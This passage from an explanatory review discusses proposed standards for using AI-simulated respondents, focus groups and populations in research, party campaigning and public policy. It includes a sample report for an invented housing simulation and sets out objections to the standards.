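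Wu and colleagues also want researchers to look for findings that contradict their own. In repeated prisoner's dilemma games, one study found that some models forgave betrayal more readily than people do, while another found that models could permanently stop cooperating after a betrayal. Someone who read only one of these studies could easily mistake a quirk of certain models for a fact about human cooperation.

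The questions that pass the test may be those for which a simulation adds least, as Wu and colleagues partly acknowledge, because a few equations can often predict the outcome when everyone in a population behaves alike. The list of unsuitable questions also shouldn't be permanent. Most of the reviewed studies used models such as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and Park and colleagues have since reached 87% of the real spread of answers by adding interviews and survey data. A researcher who has measured realistic variation in simulated answers to a similar question has a good reason to simulate a question on the list.

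### When a political party may use simulated voters

*Fake Plastic Voters* (Novelli, Argota Sánchez-Vaquerizo and colleagues, 2026) proposes rules for political parties that want to simulate focus groups, which are moderated discussions, usually among six to ten people. The rules start with the party's purpose. If a party wants to learn how voters form and justify their views in conversation, it needs a real group, however low the stakes, because simulated participants agree too readily, drift out of character and leave out minority views. AI may still help to plan the session or analyse the transcript.

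If the party wants to compare messages or test them in different scenarios, the requirements depend on how it will use the results.

| Use of the result | Minimum requirement |
|---|---|
| Internal brainstorming | Invented personas or agents built from voter data |
| Limited and fairly reversible decisions, such as drafting a card of answers to common questions | Agents built from voter data, preferably adjusted after a quick check with real people |
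| Paid advertising or voter targeting | Agents adjusted after a check with real people, followed by live groups or experiments before launch |

Novelli and colleagues work through an invented campaign with three messages. Simulated swing voters respond most to message A, but real groups find B more relatable. The party chooses B, simulates an opponent's attacks on it, finds a weakness on cost, and tests a revised version on a real group. The example illustrates the procedure but is not evidence that it works. It also requires real groups for a medium-risk decision, even though a well-grounded simulation would be enough under the rules.

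A more serious weakness is that the rules rank simulations by how much real data went into them. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* found that more data doesn't guarantee accuracy, so a party should also ask how large the simulation's error was on similar questions.

Novelli and colleagues worry that political parties will gradually lose the skill of interpreting real conversations, such as telling polite agreement from enthusiasm. A party can't rebuild that skill in the middle of an electoral crisis. The argument is plausible, though it rests on research about automation in general rather than measurements from parties.

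Novelli and colleagues would also have parties keep simulated and real results apart in internal reports, and never present simulated results to the public as real opinion. They say the team that commissions a simulation shouldn't interpret it, someone in the party should be able to demand a human focus group, and an outsider should audit high-stakes uses. They would ban three uses: simulating another party's voters to design attacks on that party, fine-tuning messages that discourage people from voting, and using simulated groups to perfect disinformation. They admit that these bans would need to be enforced.

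Even a party that followed every rule could contribute to a wider problem. In the interview with Karpas, the communication researcher Jennifer Stromer-Galley worries about leaders who ask AI what the public thinks and then repeat the answer to the public. Voters might believe that most people hold a view when nobody has checked whether they do, and some might adopt that view themselves.

### Three conditions for public policy

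Luo and colleagues set stricter conditions for simulations that inform consequential public decisions. They say nobody should treat a simulation of a marginalised group as neutral, simulate a population without its participation, or run a simulation without accountability.

Luo and colleagues argue that more data would not solve the problem with simulations of marginalised groups, because much of the data records how people behaved under discriminatory policies. Critics usually make a different objection, that models have too little data about these groups. Suppose banks refused for decades to lend in a district, so few of its residents applied for mortgages. A simulation built from records of those applications would predict little demand for home loans, and the records would seem to confirm it. Officials might accept the prediction as a technical finding when it reflects the banks' past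 conduct. Once it is in an official document, later modellers may use it as their baseline.

Luo and colleagues conclude that results broken down by characteristics such as race, income, immigration status or disability shouldn't play a significant part in policy unless the simulation meets three requirements. Its developers must have checked it against the community's own accounts, worked with the community to produce the data used to tune it, and disclosed which differences and behaviours it can't capture. If they can't meet these requirements, they should limit the simulation to groups they can validate, and the groups left out should be prominently identified in the policy record.

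They argue for participation on ethical, practical and political grounds. The ethical argument is that a simulation exploits people's experience if it uses it without their consent or any benefit to them. The practical one is that residents can spot false assumptions about their lives that technical reviewers would miss. The political one is that how to share out housing depends on what a society owes its members, but a simulation can make it look like a technical question that only modellers are qualified to discuss.

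Luo and colleagues want the people affected to help choose the scenarios, outcomes and assumptions before anyone builds the model. These people should also help validate it, receive the results in plain language and have a formal chance to contest them. Inviting comments on a finished simulation would not be enough.

It is often hard to decide who should take part. A rule allowing more flats affects the people who would move into them, but many of these people live elsewhere and belong to no local group. Existing homeowners are much easier to find, and some will oppose the rule. Luo and colleagues don't explain how to balance these interests.

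Accountability requires an official record of who commissioned the simulation, who chose its scenarios, who validated it and what it can't capture. Whoever commissioned the simulation shouldn't control its validation, and people affected by the decision need a way to challenge how officials used the results. Luo and colleagues argue that undisclosed design choices may also leave people who were harmed without a legal case, because American discrimination law requires a decision that can be traced to an identifiable actor.

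### A report for an invented housing simulation

To put this into practice, Luo and colleagues ask developers to publish "simulation development and deployment reports". They borrow the idea from model cards and datasheets, which describe AI models and datasets. Below is a short report for an invented city that wants to let homeowners add a flat to their property.

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
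| Who built the simulation? | A university team built it for the planning department, which supports the new rule. |
| How did they build it, and whom did they consult? | The team made 5,000 agents from census records and a city survey. Two tenants' groups and a homeowners' association helped to choose the scenarios. Nobody consulted people who hope to move to the city. |
| How did they validate it, and why is that sufficient? | An independent polling firm asked 400 owners and 400 renters the same ten yes-or-no questions. The average gap was 4 points for owners and 11 for renters. The team considers this sufficient for a rough picture of owners' opinions, but not renters'. |
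| Who should interpret the results? | Planning staff, an outside statistician and members of the three groups. |
| How should people use the results? | To find possible objections and hardships for staff to investigate. They should not use them to estimate renters' opinions, future rents or the number of new flats. |
| How has the city used it, and what went well or badly? | Agents complained about parking, and a street survey confirmed a shortage in two districts. No agent mentioned that older owners struggle to get building loans, which came up at the first public meeting. |

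This report is useful because it includes the validation figures. With 400 people in each group, chance alone would produce an average gap of about two points, so the 11-point gap for renters is almost certainly a real bias. If the team had written only that it "validated the simulation against survey data", it would have answered the question without telling readers about this bias.

The six questions don't cover how many versions the team ran, so a department could answer them all truthfully and still publish only its most favourable result. The report should list every run.

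### Who has to follow these standards

These are all academic proposals, so nobody is obliged to follow them. Professional codes have more force, but only over members. The American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR) requires its members to disclose who paid for a study, how they recruited the sample and how they collected the data. Members who described recruitment honestly would reveal that a synthetic sample had no respondents. ESOMAR, an international market research association, also has a code for its members. A software company or advocacy group can publish a simulated poll without joining either body.

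The Pew Research Center's decision not to model public opinion with AI applies only to its own work, but Prolific, a company that recruits people for surveys, takes a similar view. According to Research Live's *Synthetic respondents can’t replace human measurement, finds Prolific study*, Prolific's researchers surveyed 996 Americans and tried to reproduce the results with simulated respondents, some built from interview transcripts. They concluded that simulations suit exploratory research but can't replace measurement. Prolific would lose business if simulations replaced people, but researchers with no such stake have reached similar conclusions.

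People who receive simulations can also set conditions for accepting them. The poll aggregator 50+1, for example, excludes synthetic polls, and it can do so without their makers' cooperation as long as it can recognise them.

| Safeguard | Failure it addresses | Who could enforce it | Has anyone tried it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum standard of Larooij and Törnberg | Researchers mistake convincing output for accurate output | Journals and reviewers | In a review of 35 published studies |
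| Boundary of Wu and colleagues | Claims depend on variety that the agents lack | Journals and reviewers | In a review of 21 published studies |
| Rules of Novelli and colleagues | A party bases a risky decision on simulated voters | The party itself | Only in an invented example |
| Conditions of Luo and colleagues | A policy harms people who had no say in the simulation | Governments that commission simulations | Apparently not |
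| Development and deployment reports | Users don't know how developers built or tested a simulation | Buyers and governments | Similar documents exist for AI models and datasets |
| Professional disclosure codes | Readers don't know how a pollster got its result | Professional bodies, for members only | Yes, for surveys of people |
| Exclusion of synthetic polls | Readers mistake a simulation for a poll | Anyone who publishes or collects polls | Yes, by 50+1 |

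### Objections to the standards

If records of a group's behaviour reflect past discrimination, it is unclear what researchers should compare a simulation of that group with. Luo and colleagues would use the community's own accounts, and they count any disagreement as a failure of the model. This goes too far, because people can also be wrong about what they will do. A disagreement is a good reason to investigate both the model and the accounts. New events provide better evidence. If a bank starts to lend in a district that other banks avoided, researchers can compare the applications it receives with a prediction they recorded in advance, although they can do this only after somebody has changed the policy.

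Independent validation can also cost as much as the survey that the simulation was supposed to replace. A sample of 200 people gives a margin of error of about seven points on a yes-or-no question. To check five groups that precisely, the city would need 1,000 people, and it could ask them its original questions instead. The expense makes more sense if the city will use the simulation for many similar questions later, or if researchers also use the human sample to correct the simulation's results. Otherwise the city should probably run the survey.

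Voluntary standards don't bind people with bad intentions. Luo and colleagues reply that governments will probably adopt simulations slowly and that few people build them for policy, so voluntary norms could still have an influence. They also appeal to developers' self-interest. After the Three Mile Island nuclear accident in 1979, opposition to nuclear power rose steadily, and public support took more than forty years to recover. One conspicuous failure might do similar damage to simulations. But a careless company shares that damage with the whole field and keeps the money from its own sales, so voluntary standards are more likely to reduce honest mistakes than deliberate misuse. A ministry could do more by refusing any simulation that comes without a report, though this wouldn't affect an attacker who never shows the results to anyone.

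Strict rules might also block harmless work, such as a student's trial run of a questionnaire. Anthis and colleagues think simulations are already justified for pilot and exploratory studies, but would wait for better methods before using them for complete studies without human subjects. They also encourage researchers to publicly register a simulation's predictions, along with those of human experts, before collecting the real data. Successful predictions in one field would justify more confidence in simulations in that field.

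Most of the proposed standards are compatible with this view. Novelli and colleagues allow invented personas for brainstorming. Luo and colleagues present their ban on simulating people without those people's participation as a condition for consequential decisions, which would exempt the student, although the ban itself sounds absolute.

Errors in an exploratory simulation can do lasting harm when researchers use it to choose what to test next. If a campaign uses simulated voters to narrow 50 messages to five, a later test on real people can expose a bad message among the five, but not a better one among the 45 already dropped. The campaign could add a few rejected messages, chosen at random, to the human test. If one of them beats the five, the campaign has found a better message and has reason to distrust the simulation.
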